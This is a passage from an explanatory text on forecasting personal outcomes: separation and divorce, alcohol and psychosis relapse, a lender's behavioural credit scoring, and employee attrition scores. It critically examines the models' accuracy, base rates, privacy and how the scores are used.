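In *What Tears Couples Apart*, Arpino, Le Moglie and Mencarini (2021) did what Heyman and Slep had asked for. They used a German survey that interviews the same households every year, and selected 2,038 couples who had married or moved in together between 1984 and 2015. The survey followed each couple for 12 years on average and produced 18,613 yearly records. Of these couples, 914 (45 percent) split up. The researchers chose 28 predictors that earlier studies had linked to separation, including both partners' ages, incomes, health, personalities and life satisfaction, and the woman's share of the housework.

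They first fitted five versions of the kind of regression that demographers normally use. They measured how well each version ranked the couples it was built on, then rebuilt it on half of the sample and tested it on the other half. They also tried a random survival forest, which in this case averages the forecasts of 1,000 decision trees. Each tree learns from a random selection of the records, and the researchers can test it on the roughly one-third left out. The table gives the AUC for separations up to four points in time.

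| Years | Regressions, same couples | Regressions, held-out half | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.51–0.52 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.85–0.88 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| 15 | 0.76–0.79 | 0.49–0.50 | 0.63 |
| 25 | 0.57–0.77 | 0.57–0.58 | 0.59 |

At one year, the regressions seemed excellent but were hardly better than tossing a coin. This drop is larger than the one Heyman and Slep found, and it happened with far more couples than Gottman ever studied. A researcher who reported only the first column, as most earlier studies of separation in effect did, would not have seen the problem.

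The forest did clearly better than the regressions. Its AUC of 0.71 is about as good as that of the invented model in the example of 1,000 employees, where the flagged staff quit at three times the average rate. Arpino and colleagues still call the forest's accuracy limited, given that they had included the most important predictors in the literature. Its lead over the regressions may be slightly too large, because each tree was trained on about two-thirds of the records and the regressions on half.

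Some of the forest's success probably comes from the easy distinction between married and unmarried couples. About 30 percent of the records concern couples who lived together without being married, and such couples separate more often. The forest might therefore do worse at forecasting divorce, where it would have to rank only married couples. Marital status was one of the four most useful predictors, along with the man's life satisfaction, the woman's, and her share of the housework. Neither partner's income helped much. Low life satisfaction may be an early sign of a separation that one partner is already considering.

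Joel and colleagues (2020) pooled many datasets on couples to study relationship quality rather than breakups. They found that changes in quality over time were largely unpredictable, which resembles the results for marriage and income in the families study. Knowing how happy a couple say they are now does not help much in predicting who will become less happy.

The reasons people give for divorcing suggest why tests on new couples can miss later divorces. Sliding vs Deciding, a marriage researcher's blog, cites a national survey, with interviews in 1980 and 1997, in which people who had divorced were asked the cause. The most common answers were infidelity, incompatibility, drinking or drug use, and growing apart. A film of a couple in year one can't show an affair that begins in year seven, and a questionnaire that both spouses fill in may not reveal an affair already under way.

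### A lender's inference from marriage counselling

A company can act on signs of marital trouble without a good divorce forecast, and at least one seems to have done so. In June 2008 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued CompuCredit, which marketed credit cards to people with poor or middling credit records. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2008), the company told new customers they could use its Aspire Core Visa, which had a limit of up to $3,250, "whenever and wherever" they wanted. It then used a "behavioral" scoring model to lower customers' limits if they made certain kinds of purchase.

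The complaint lists payments to marriage counsellors, personal counsellors, direct marketing firms, tyre retreading and repair shops, bars and nightclubs, pool halls, pawnshops and massage parlours. Cash advances also counted against customers, although the company advertised them as a benefit of the card. In some cases the company cut the limit below what the customer owed and then charged an over-limit fee. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, brought parallel charges. The FDIC's *CompuCredit Notice of Charges* puts the number of Core accounts opened between 2001 and June 2006 at 4,255,799, but does not give the number whose limits the company cut.

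CompuCredit was trying to forecast who would fail to pay, and divorce mattered to it only as a possible cause. Neither agency explains why marriage counselling lowered a score. The likely reasoning, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Buy Amway Products, Get Drink, Play Pool* spells out for several items on the list, is that divorce is associated with money trouble. A payment to a counsellor suggests a troubled marriage, which may end in divorce and then in missed payments. The company may equally have just noticed that customers who paid counsellors defaulted more often.

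If the lender did treat counselling as a sign of divorce, and divorce as a sign of default, each step weakens the signal. Suppose that 5 percent of cardholders who don't divorce default in a year, compared with 15 percent of those who do. Suppose also that paying a counsellor raises the chance of divorce within the year from 2 percent to 20 percent, a very strong signal by the standards of this field. The customer's risk of default then rises from 5.2 percent to 7 percent. Ninety-three in 100 such customers would pay as usual, and the lender would have cut their credit because they were trying to repair a marriage. Across four million accounts, a difference of 1.8 points might still be worth money to a lender.

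CompuCredit said the lawsuit had no merit. Its general counsel argued that each use of a card is a new decision to lend, and that such scoring models were "commonplace across the industry", according to a BusinessWeek article quoted by Hitched (2008), a marriage blog.

The FTC alleged that CompuCredit deceived customers by not adequately telling them that such purchases could reduce their credit. It did not accuse the company of making a bad forecast or using a forbidden one. From early 2005 at least one mailing mentioned "behavior scoring", but the FTC considered the notice too inconspicuous for customers to notice or understand.

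CompuCredit settled in December 2008 without admitting a violation. The FTC (2008) estimated that customers would receive more than $114 million in credits and about $3.7 million in cash refunds. These sums reversed fees and covered the whole case, which also included hidden charges on another card and a misleading debt repayment scheme. CompuCredit also agreed to pay the FDIC a $2.4 million penalty. The terms the FTC announced require clearer disclosure and forbid misrepresentation, but they do not bar the company from lowering a customer's limit after a visit to a marriage counsellor.

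## Relapse: forecasts from daily questions and from phone records

Divorce is hard to forecast partly because years can pass between the information and the outcome. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison studied relapse into drinking, where the gap was only days or hours. They asked people who had recently stopped drinking to answer a few questions on their phones four times a day, and used the answers to forecast whether each person would soon drink again. Their model did far better on people whose data had not been used to build it than the best divorce model did on new couples.

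The researchers forecast lapses, or single episodes of drinking, rather than relapses into harmful drinking. People can usually say to the hour when a lapse began, whereas researchers define relapse in different ways and struggle to say when one starts. A lapse does not always lead to a relapse, so a warning of a lapse leaves time to prevent a relapse.

Between 2017 and 2019 the group recruited people in Madison who had gone one to eight weeks without alcohol, had at least four symptoms of alcohol use disorder and wanted to stay abstinent. For about three months, 151 of them answered the questionnaires and shared other data, including call and text records. Eighty-four drank at least once. The typical participant reported one lapse, but the average was nearly seven because some people drank often. One person reported 75. The group has since tried several kinds of data on these same people,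 so the sources can be compared.

### How answers become a forecast

In each questionnaire, people reported any new drinking and when it began. They also rated their strongest urge to drink since the last questionnaire, any risky, stressful or pleasant events, and their current mood. Every morning they rated how likely they were to drink in the coming week.

Wyant, Sant'Ana and colleagues, in *Machine learning models for temporally precise lapse prediction in alcohol use disorder* (2024), turned the answers into forecasts for the next day as follows:

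1. They picked a moment, such as midnight on a person's 30th day, and set aside everything the person reported later.
2. They summarised the earlier answers as features, the variables a model uses. For craving, these included the lowest, middle and highest ratings over the past 12, 24, 48, 72 and 168 hours, and the gap between each of these and the person's own average. They also calculated how often the person had drunk in each period. With facts such as age and the day of the week, this made 286 features.
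3. They labelled the next 24 hours, called the prediction window. If a drinking episode began in the window, it was a lapse. It counted as "no lapse" only if the person also drank nothing in the 24 hours before and after it. They dropped windows that met neither condition.
4. They moved forward one hour and did the same again.

This produced 274,179 windows, 7.7 percent of which contained a lapse. The amount of independent information is much smaller, because there were only about 1,000 drinking episodes, and each could fall in 24 overlapping windows. To test the models on new people, the researchers put all of a person's windows in either the data used to build a model or the data used to test it.

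Dropping windows made the labels more reliable, but it probably also made the test easier than real use. A model will tend to give a high score on the day after someone drinks, which is a false alarm if the person then stays sober. The test left out such days, but a phone app would have to score them too.

### The next hour, the next day and two weeks ahead

The researchers built separate models for the next week, day and hour. The table gives each model's AUC, its recall and precision at one cut-off, and its recall at a cut-off high enough that 70 percent of flags are correct.

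| Window | Windows with a lapse | AUC | Recall | Precision | Recall at 70% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 25.4% | 0.89 | 82% | 63% | 72% |
| Day | 7.7% | 0.90 | 83% | 30% | 47% |
| Hour | 0.4% | 0.93 | 86% | 2.5% | 33% |

The model for the next hour has the highest AUC but by far the lowest precision, because so few hours contain a lapse. The day model's precision is also low for the same reason. If 75 of 1,000 days contain a lapse, the day model flags about 62 of them, along with about 143 of the 925 sober days. Seven in ten of its flags are therefore false alarms, although researchers usually call an AUC like this model's excellent.

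Wyant and colleagues advise extreme caution about telling patients that they will or will not lapse, and prefer to use the probability itself. A 30 percent chance of drinking today is about four times the average risk, which is useful to know even though the person will probably stay sober.

A same-day warning is of little use if the person needs an appointment with a therapist. Wyant, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting alcohol lapse risk up to two weeks in advance*, therefore kept the 24-hour window but moved it further into the future. AUC was 0.91 when the window began immediately, 0.89 when it began one day later, 0.88 after three days, 0.87 after a week and 0.85 after two weeks. They describe the loss as modest and say the extra notice is probably worth it.

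The loss is larger if the scores must be accurate as probabilities, not just in the right order. The models' raw scores were poorly calibrated, so the researchers adjusted them. R² can be calculated from the average squared gap between score and outcome, which they report. After the adjustment, it was about 0.4 for the next day but only about 0.1 for a day two weeks away. Before the adjustment, it was about zero for the next day and negative for two weeks. Even the adjusted two-week scores were too high for the people with the highest risk.

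### Why earlier drinking predicts so much

Earlier drinking was the most important group of features in all these models. In the 2024 study, a model that used only whether the person had already lapsed more than once during the study had an AUC of 0.78 for predicting a lapse the next day. The full model had an AUC of 0.90, a much larger improvement over a single variable than most of the complex models in the American families study achieved.

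Much of the predictive strength of earlier drinking comes from differences between people. Suppose that 50 of 100 people never drink, and the other 50 each drink on one random day a week. A model that can tell the two groups apart, but can't predict which day anyone will drink, has an AUC of 0.77, because it ranks every drinking day above all the abstainers' days and ties it with the drinkers' sober days. The published AUCs reflect both how well a model separates people and how well it picks out a particular person's risky days. A patient who already knows that she drinks most weeks needs to know which days are risky, and the AUCs don't measure that ability separately.

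The models had less information before someone's first lapse in the study. AUC was 0.78 to 0.79 for first lapses at every lead time, compared with 0.87 to 0.94 for later ones. Wyant and colleagues say this is not necessarily a problem, because support after a first lapse can stop it from becoming a relapse. That is reasonable if the aim is to prevent relapse. But all the participants wanted not to drink at all, and the models were less accurate at predicting the first lapse, which they had to avoid to meet that goal.

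The morning question about the chance of drinking in the coming week was the next most important. As in the Dutch births competition, people knew something about their own future that other data did not capture. But the question mattered less than half as much for forecasts two weeks ahead as for the next day, while risky situations, which people may be able to foresee, mattered more.

### Weaker forecasts for some groups

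The 2026 models did worse for women, people below the federal poverty line, and people who were Hispanic or not White. The table shows how much lower the AUC was for each group.

| Comparison | Next day | Two weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 0.04 lower | 0.10 lower |
| Below the poverty line, compared with above | 0.01 lower | 0.04 lower |
| Non-White or Hispanic, compared with non-Hispanic White | 0.13 lower | 0.13 lower |

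Only 20 participants were non-White or Hispanic, so the size of that gap is very uncertain, but it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The gap may exist because the models had so few of these participants to learn from.

That explanation doesn't work for women, who made up half of the participants. Wyant and colleagues suggest that the questions may suit men better, because researchers mostly left women out of addiction treatment studies before a 1993 US law required their inclusion. Women may also face more stigma for drinking and report less of it. In that case, both the data and the forecasts would be wrong, and recruiting more women would not fix them.

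### Call and text records from the same people

Answering four questionnaires a day is a burden, and people may not keep it up for years. Call and text records require almost no effort from them. In *Evaluating cellular communication sensing for lapse risk prediction during early recovery*, Wyant, Yu and Curtin (2026) tested whether these records could predict lapses in 144 of the same participants.

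Once a month, staff copied each participant's log of calls and texts. The study used the contact, the time of each call or text and the length of calls, but not what anyone wrote. Participants also answered seven questions about everyone they had contacted at least twice that month, such as whether they had drunk together and whether the contact supported their recovery. The resulting data covered 375,912 calls and messages. At 4 a.m. each day, the models forecast whether each participant would drink in the next 24 hours. Participants drank on 7.5 percent of days.

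| Data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Phone records alone | 0.59 |
| Phone records and baseline facts | 0.67 |
| Baseline facts alone | 0.69 |

The baseline facts are what people said about themselves at the start, including their age, income, cravings and confidence that they could stay sober. Adding months of phone records to these facts did not improve the forecasts, and the small drop from 0.69 to 0.67 may be due to chance.

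An AUC of 0.59 is better than guessing, but because lapses are rare, most of the model's flags would be false alarms. A model at that level might flag 40 percent of lapses and 22 percent of sober days. In 1,000 days with 75 lapses, that would be 30 correct flags and about 204 false alarms, a precision of 13 percent.

The comparison with the questionnaires is not quite fair, because the phone models did not use the drinking that people reported during the study. But the rule based only on earlier lapses (AUC 0.78) also did better than phone records and baseline facts combined. People can report whether they drank yesterday, which call logs do not directly record.

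The useful part of the phone records depended on participants' descriptions of their contacts, which let the researchers separate drinkers from non-drinkers. More contact with drinkers went with a higher risk, and more contact with non-drinkers with a lower one. The final model did not retain the number of calls and texts or the length of calls.

Phone records are also incomplete. The logs left out apps such as WhatsApp, and participants could delete messages before a download, perhaps including those about plans to drink. Apple restricts apps from reading calls and texts, so a live version would hardly work on iPhones. Wyant and colleagues think location data is more promising. By November 2025 the group had built a model that uses location and only one questionnaire a day, with a reported AUC above 0.90.

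### Psychosis relapse and phone sensors

Researchers have relied more on passive data to forecast relapse in psychosis, the return of symptoms such as hallucinations or delusions after a period of remission. A psychotic relapse is not a decision, but forecasting it raises the same questions about accuracy and monitoring. Patients see clinicians only occasionally and may not remember small changes between appointments, whereas a phone can record sleep, movement and calls every day.

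A common method is anomaly detection, in which a model learns a patient's usual pattern and raises an alarm when a day differs sharply from it. Cohen, Naslund and colleagues (2023), in *Relapse prediction in schizophrenia with smartphone digital phenotyping during COVID-19*, tried this for up to 12 months with 76 patients in the United States and India, 20 of whom relapsed. *Psychotic relapse prediction via biomarker monitoring*, a systematic review by Smyrnis, Theleritis and colleagues (2024), reports that the researchers linked 13 of the 188 alarms, or 6.9 percent, to a relapse.

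Alarms were about twice as common in the month before a relapse as at other times, so the phone data did contain some signal. But most days are not close to a relapse, so 175 of the 188 alarms were still false. The review also gives a recall of 0.6 percent, which probably counts days rather than relapses, since detecting even one of the 20 relapses would give 5 percent. If so, nearly all the days close to a relapse had no alarm.

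Other studies have similar problems. *Using AI to Detect Psychosis Relapse* (Ghelfi, Healy and colleagues, 2026) found only ten studies that used AI methods, with between 7 and 268 participants. Four used the same group of American patients and three used the same group of Greek patients, so they provide less independent evidence than ten separate studies would. Reported AUCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.78. One model caught 77 percent of relapses, but only 6 percent of its flags were correct.

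Some of the false alarms may have been useful. In one of the ten studies, which used Facebook posts, researchers checked the medical records and found that many false alarms came when the patient was getting worse, though not enough to count as a relapse. If so, precision understates what a clinician could learn from an alarm, though the clinician still wouldn't know which alarms to act on.

Ghelfi and colleagues say it is difficult to recommend any of the approaches for clinical use. Another review, *Biomarkers for Predicting Clinical Deterioration in Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders* (2026), says the field "remains in methodological infancy".

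Asking patients questions may help predict relapse here too. *Using smartphone-based assessment of social experience to predict relapse in first-episode psychosis* (2026) followed 256 people in England and Wales who had answered questions on their phones for up to 30 days. A fifth relapsed within a year. People who felt better about their contact with others relapsed less often, but whether they were alone or in company had no consistent link with relapse. Phone sensors are better suited to detecting whether people are in company than how they feel about it.

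### What patients say about being monitored

Eisner, Ball and colleagues (2025), in *Using Passive Sensing to Predict Psychosis Relapse*, interviewed 58 people with psychosis in the United Kingdom about a planned system that would combine phone and wearable sensors with questionnaires. Forty-three recognised possible privacy problems, but they differed in how much they minded. Seven reacted very strongly, including one who compared the system to being asked to "basically wear a wire", and 25 had few concerns. Location tracking worried people most, and some said it could make paranoia worse.

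Many of the objections were about clinicians seeing the data. Participants expected disapproval if their location showed they were in a pub, and feared it might reveal an affair or an abusive relationship. Some thought they would change their behaviour to look well. One person who sometimes preferred to stay in after working from home said they would feel obliged to go out so that the data showed it.

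Behaviour like this would also make the forecast less accurate. If patients go out just so that the phone records it, or leave the phone at home on a bad day, the data will be least reliable when a relapse may be near. Eisner and colleagues report that patients wanted to choose which data to share and to pause the collection. These choices would leave gaps, as one participant pointed out, but a system that patients refuse to use would collect no data.

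Several others said they would accept a loss of privacy if it helped them stay well, and one liked the idea of being watched over. Nobody in the study had used the system, so these opinions may not predict how many patients would accept it or keep using it.

### Sending the forecast to the patient

The Wisconsin group plans to give its forecasts to the people they are about, whereas medical scores such as those for opioid risk usually go to clinicians. Its 2025 protocol, *Maximizing Engagement, Trust, and Clinical Benefit of AI-Generated Recovery Support Messages*, describes a trial with 304 US adults who have alcohol use disorder, want to abstain and last drank between one week and three months earlier. They answer a short questionnaire every evening and share their location. After the first week, they receive a link to a new message at 5 a.m. every day for 16 weeks.

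GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, writes the messages. Each one encourages the person's recovery, and may include up to four other elements:

- the person's risk of a lapse that day (low, moderate or high) and whether it has risen or fallen over two weeks
- one factor behind the forecast, such as craving
- a recovery activity suited to that risk
- a style and tone that match the person's own preferences rather than another participant's.

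The researchers randomly assign each person one of 16 combinations of elements. About half of the participants will therefore learn their risk, and the researchers can compare how the two groups fare. That comparison tests uplift, which the accuracy figures don't measure. A warning might prompt someone to call a friend, or it might convince them that they are bound to drink.

The trial's main outcome is the number of days on which people open the message, and drinking is a secondary outcome. People may open the messages regularly and still drink just as much. Everyone in the trial gets some kind of message, so it can't show whether messages are better than none. The researchers intend to refine the system before testing it against no messages.

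The risk levels may also alarm people too often. A chance above 20 percent counts as high and one of 5 percent or less as low. According to the protocol, those cut-offs are at about the 60th and 10th percentiles of the model's scores for the original participants. If that is right, a patient like them would read "high risk" on about two mornings in five. The average score would also have been at least 10.5 percent, which is too high because only 7.7 percent of the daily windows contained a lapse.

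Enrolment was due to begin in December 2025, and Wyant and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the project had recently started. The group has not yet published any results.

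## Employees who may quit: Hewlett-Packard's scores and an experiment in a spa chain

The Wisconsin researchers send each forecast to the person it concerns, whereas Hewlett-Packard (HP), the computer maker, began forecasting in 2011 which employees would quit and gave the scores to a few senior managers without telling most of the employees. Resignations in one team then fell, but without a comparison group HP could not show that the scores were the reason. The closest thing to a proper test is a trial in a Chinese spa chain. Quits fell clearly where managers talked to workers picked at random, and less clearly where they talked to unhappy workers, who were more likely to leave. The difference between the two methods may be due to chance.

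### Hewlett-Packard's Flight Risk score

Eric Siegel, a consultant, described Hewlett-Packard's scores in a book and again in *Predictive Analytics* (2013), an article for INFORMS, a society of professional analysts. HP had more than 330,000 employees at the time. Two of its analysts in Bangalore, Gitali Halder and Anindya Dey, gathered two years of records on salaries, raises, job ratings and job rotations, along with whether each person had quit. They trained a model to recognise the combinations associated with quitting and used it to give each employee a single number, the Flight Risk score.

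Unsurprisingly, people with higher salaries, more raises and better ratings were less likely to quit, and job rotations also helped to keep people. Across HP as a whole, promotion went with a lower risk of leaving. But in a team of about 300 people who managed the pay of HP's sales staff, those with more promotions were more likely to quit, unless they had also had a sizeable raise. One possible reason is that a better title makes it easier to find another job, and the lack of better pay gives someone a reason to look.

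The 40 percent of employees with the highest scores included 75 percent of those who quit. A random 40 percent would include about 40 percent of them, so the model did 1.9 times as well as chance. Siegel does not give HP's overall quit rate or say whether the analysts tested the model on employees whose records they had not used to build it.

If 100 of every 1,000 employees quit, the model would flag 400 people, of whom 75 would quit, a precision of 19 percent. Of the 600 unflagged employees, 25 would quit, or about 4 percent. The AUC would be about 0.69, or a little higher if the model also ranked people well within the two groups. The forecast is useful to a company that wants to know where its risks are, but it is a weak basis for judging one person, because four in five flagged employees would stay.

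HP kept the scores confidential and delivered them only to selected high-level managers. Halder said that employees did not know about the model, and that HP meant to use it to make adjustments that would keep people, not to penalise them. Limiting access makes an employee's own supervisor less likely to hold a score against her. But she can't point out a mistake in a score she doesn't know exists, and Siegel reports that some people worried that a wrong score could mark them as disloyal.

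Accounts differ on how widely HP used the system. In his INFORMS article, Siegel writes that HP gives a score to each of its 330,000 workers. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted on Siegel's site Predictive Analytics World, reported that HP "piloted" the system in 2011 and that using it across the company could save $300 million. CBS News' *Should you predict which employees will quit?* also refers to a pilot group. Perhaps the analysts calculated scores for everyone but managers acted on them in only one team, though this is a guess. All three accounts rely on Siegel, so they can't confirm one another.

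### A fall from 20 to 15 percent

HP's evidence that the scores worked comes from the team that managed sales pay. According to Siegel, the team's turnover, which had been 20 percent in some regions, fell to 15 percent and kept falling. HP credited the forecasts with helping, but several other things could have caused the drop.

- HP may have chosen the team because its turnover was unusually high. A figure that is high partly by bad luck tends to drop the next year, whatever anyone does.
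- The numbers are small. If one of those regions had 100 staff, the fall would mean 15 departures instead of 20. Chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about one time in five, even if each person's risk had not changed.
- The people most inclined to leave may already have left, or other employers may have been hiring less.
- Managers who know that head office is watching their turnover may treat everyone better, with or without a list of names.

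Once HP knew that promotions without a good raise were associated with resignations in that team, it could have changed how it paid all newly promoted staff, without labeling anyone a flight risk. Siegel doesn't say whether it did.

The analysts estimated that HP could save $300 million on replacing staff and on lost productivity. This estimate has the same weakness, because it assumes that managers can persuade the people the model flags to stay.

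### IBM's 95 percent

In April 2019 Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, claimed at a CNBC conference that IBM could identify with roughly 95 percent accuracy which employees were about to quit, and that this had saved $300 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's 'predictive attrition program' can identify employees about to quit*. The NZ Herald gives the forecast period as six months. IBM had patented the tool and was selling it to other companies, but it published no base rate, precision or method. The blogger pbokelly (2019), in *IBM artificial intelligence can predict with 95% accuracy*, quotes CNBC's report that Rometty would not explain "the secret sauce".

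An accuracy of 95 percent is hard to interpret without knowing what share of employees leave. If 50 of every 1,000 IBM employees leave within six months, predicting that nobody will leave is also 95 percent accurate. A model with that accuracy could identify only one of the 50 leavers or all of them.

The $300 million figure depends on how many people stayed because of the tool. Brian Kropp of Gartner, an advisory firm whose clients include IBM, told the Herald that replacing someone costs about half that person's salary. To save $300 million at an average salary of $100,000, IBM would have had to keep 6,000 people who would otherwise have left. To know how many stayed because of the tool, IBM would need to compare them with similar employees whom managers left alone, and it has not described such a comparison.

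As an example of how the tool worked, Diane Gherson, IBM's head of human resources, told the Herald that it had flagged a software engineer who had not risen as fast as three women from her university course. All four had been at IBM for four years. The engineer's manager didn't know that she was comparing herself with the others. IBM gave her mentoring and more demanding assignments, and she stayed. Because IBM acted, nobody can check whether she would otherwise have left or was only mildly annoyed and never likely to go.

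Gherson also said that managers heard about employees with scarce skills and could offer them raises, promotions or public recognition, while the programme left out low performers. Two people with the same score could therefore be treated very differently, depending on how much the company wanted to keep them. IBM said it did not analyse employees' email or social media accounts for its forecasts.

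Even a model that worked in 2019 may not have worked for long. Lewis (2021), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, points out that the Covid-19 pandemic changed people's reasons for staying in or leaving a job. A model trained on resignations before 2020 would have learned some reasons that no longer applied.

### Studies of fictional employees

Much of the academic research on predicting which employees will quit uses data on people who do not exist. IBM released 1,470 employee records for practice and described them as "a fictional data set created by IBM data scientists" (quoted in tidymodels' *Job attrition*). Benabou, Touhami and Sabri (2025) trained nine types of model on these records in *Predicting Employee Turnover Using Machine Learning Techniques*. Of the 14 recent studies they list on the same question, ten used only the IBM records, and an eleventh used them along with two other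 datasets.

A model that does well on this data is detecting patterns that IBM's staff put there. Benabou and colleagues found that fictional employees with low pay and frequent overtime were more likely to leave. The same may be true of real employees, but these records are not evidence of that, or of how accurate a forecast would be in a real company. The researchers still recommend two of their models to human-resources managers.

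The results are also less impressive than they look, because most employees in the IBM data stayed. The dataset has 237 leavers and 1,233 stayers, according to a description on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so predicting that everyone stays is right 84 percent of the time. The best models in the studies that Benabou and colleagues list were between 81 and 98 percent accurate on this data. Three of them, at 81, 82.5 and 82.8 percent, did worse than predicting that everyone stays.

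In the same list, studies of real employees report accuracies of 83 percent at an aluminium company, 99 percent at another company, and 64 percent in a survey across Europe. The European survey asked whether people intended to leave, not whether they left. Because the studies predict different outcomes and the list gives no base rates, we can't tell from these figures whether some workforces are easier to forecast than others.

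*Predicting employee attrition and explaining its determinants* (Manafi Varkiani, Pattarin and colleagues, 2025) used records from a large Italian financial company. Of the 5,767 records, 309 (5.4 percent) belonged to people who had resigned. The researchers trained several models on 70 or 80 percent of the records and tested them on the rest. Most had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.87, but a random forest's was close to 1, a perfect score.

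The near-perfect result is hard to trust because the records of people who stayed date from January 2012 to June 2019, while the resignations all date from 2019. A flexible model could therefore learn to tell the periods apart, for instance because pay and bonuses, its two most important variables, had changed over the years. The researchers acknowledge that the two groups come from different periods, but only to explain why they could not study changes over time.

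They also created artificial records to make up for the small number of leavers. If they did this before setting aside the test group, near-copies of the same person could have ended up in both the training data and the test group, which would make the test much too easy. It isn't clear which step came first.

The lower AUCs may also be too high, because the difference in dates affects every model. A test closer to real use would require building the model on one year's staff and forecasting the next year's resignations, with leavers and stayers in their true proportions.

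An earlier project came nearer to that. Hot Air's *This algorithm can predict when workers are about to quit* (2019) describes researchers who scored people from public information. They combined events that might unsettle a workforce, such as bad news about the company, lawsuits and changes in its share price, with facts such as a person's tenure, skills and number of past jobs. The people they rated most open to a new job were 63 percent more likely to have one later. If 10 percent of the others had moved, about 16 percent of the top-rated people would have. The scores had some predictive value, but much less than the accuracy figures in the other studies suggest.

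### What managers do with a score

Companies have bought and built such tools for years without waiting for better evidence. Google developed a formula that used appraisals, promotions and pay to identify which of its 20,000 employees were likely to leave, according to Personnel Today's *Google works out mathematical formula*. HR Dive reported that the payroll company ADP tested a tool that calculated each employee's odds of leaving from facts such as salary and commuting time. Fast Company Middle East describes a newer product, HRSignal, which uses data bought from brokers to give each worker a risk score from 1 to 99. An employer can control and correct its own personnel files, but it has much less control over data from brokers.

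Scores from any of these tools can do harm if managers respond to them badly. In a 2020 article for SHRM, the US association for human-resources staff, the analyst Ben Eubanks warned that managers may stop offering training to someone they expect to leave, even though the chance to develop is one of the main reasons people stay. In Harvard D3's *They know when you're going to quit*, a student similarly worried that an employer might hold back a promotion because people with a similar background tend to leave after two years.

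Helen Poitevin of Gartner told SHRM that a manager "can never un-know" who has a high score. Another analyst, George LaRocque, pointed out that the reason for a score may be temporary. Someone who moves in with a relative during a family crisis may have a longer commute, and a model that uses commuting time will raise that person's score. If an untrained manager confronts the employee about leaving, the conversation may lead them to quit.

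Poitevin and LaRocque both advise companies to tell managers about team-wide risks without naming individuals. This would prevent most of the harms above, and a company could still discover, as HP did, that promotions without raises are associated with resignations. But the company would lose the chance to help a particular person in time, as IBM says it did for its engineer. That loss matters only if managers can change a flagged employee's mind more easily than anyone else's.

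Poitevin also doubted vendors who claimed an accuracy of 90 percent or more, and suggested that 70 or 80 percent was realistic. Her doubts are reasonable, but her target, like IBM's claim, means little without a base rate.

### Talks in 157 spa stores

Wu and Liu (2021), in *Managerial Attention, Employee Attrition, and Productivity*, tested whether managers should concentrate on the people most likely to leave. They worked with a spa chain in China where about 13 percent of workers left in an average month and more than half of new workers quit within three months. Dismissals were extremely rare, so nearly all departures were voluntary.

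The researchers randomly divided 157 stores, with about 43 employees each, into three groups. From April to September 2019, managers in two groups received a weekly list of workers and had to talk privately with each one for 15 to 20 minutes. Their instructions were to behave like a friend, and they were given suggested questions about family, work, hobbies and health. Managers in the third group carried on as before.

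The two lists differed only in how the researchers chose the names. In one group of stores, they chose workers at random. In the other, they chose the workers who had given the worst answers in the past week to the company's frequent surveys on mood and wellbeing. This was a simple forecast of who might quit, made without a machine-learning score. Neither the managers nor the workers knew how the lists were made or that they were part of an experiment.

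Managers held nearly 23,000 talks. The table compares each group with the stores that had no talks. It gives changes in survey answers in standard deviations, which measure how much answers normally vary.

| Outcome | Talks with random workers | Talks with unhappy workers |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly quits | 1.8 points lower (13.9%) | 1.0 point lower (7.9%), not significant |
| Store revenue | 6.6% higher | No change |
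| Rating of managers | 0.22 higher | 0.14 higher |
| Job satisfaction | 0.10 higher | 0.19 higher |
| Stress | No clear change | 0.11 lower |
| Mental health | No clear change | 0.13 better |

Random talks clearly reduced quits. Wu and Liu also conclude that they worked better than targeted talks, but this is much less certain. They compared each kind of talk with no talks, but did not compare the two kinds directly. The two effects differ by 0.8 points a month, which is less than the margin of error on either one. Even if the true effects were the same, one result could easily be significant and the other not.

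The targeted talks also raised job satisfaction more than random talks did, and only the targeted talks clearly reduced stress and improved mental health. An employer who wanted to help unhappy staff, whether or not they were about to leave, would have good reason to prefer them. The rise in revenue is hard to explain. Wu and Liu attribute it to the lower cost of turnover, but neither the number of customers nor individual workers' sales went up.

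The AEA RCT Registry entry *Managerial Attention, Attrition, and Employee Productivity* (2019) shows that the researchers registered their plan on 5 June, about two months after the talks began. They named turnover, productivity, store results and wellbeing as the main outcomes, but did not predict which kind of talk would work better. A later version of the paper, with Huayu Xu as a third author, puts the overall effect of the talks at 1.7 points, or 13 percent, and still finds that random talks did better.

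### Why talking to unhappy workers might do less

Wu and Liu's explanation is that workers ask themselves why the manager is talking to them. A manager may care about her staff, or she may care only about the team's results, which affect her own pay. If she talks to all sorts of people, she probably cares about them, but if she turns up only when someone is struggling, the worker may suspect that she is thinking about the team's results.

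They put this into a small mathematical model. Some managers are caring and talk to workers at random. The others are selfish and talk only to struggling workers, whose performance has the most room to improve. A worker who is doing well and gets a talk can therefore be sure that his manager cares. A struggling worker can't be sure, and his estimate of the chance that his manager cares should change to

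p′ = p₀X / (p₀X + 1 − p₀)

where p₀ is the share of managers who are caring and X is the share of workers who are struggling. In Wu and Liu's numerical example, p₀ is 0.3 and X is 0.2, so p′ is 0.06/0.76, or about 8 percent. The worker thought there was a 30 percent chance that his manager cared, and after the talk he thinks there is an 8 percent chance. This happens because a selfish manager is five times as likely as a caring one to approach him. If he values having a caring manager enough, the talk does little to keep him.

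Seven months after the trial, the researchers surveyed 4,031 workers. They asked half why a manager might talk to them "when you are down or unproductive", and the other half why she might do so at random. In the first group, 47 percent chose "genuinely care about me", compared with 55 percent in the second. The share who thought she was concerned for her own productivity, or that her superior had told her to do it, was 34 percent in the first group and 23 percent in the second. Workers also rated a manager who cared about them higher than one who cared about the team's productivity, 3.9 out of 5 compared with 3.5.

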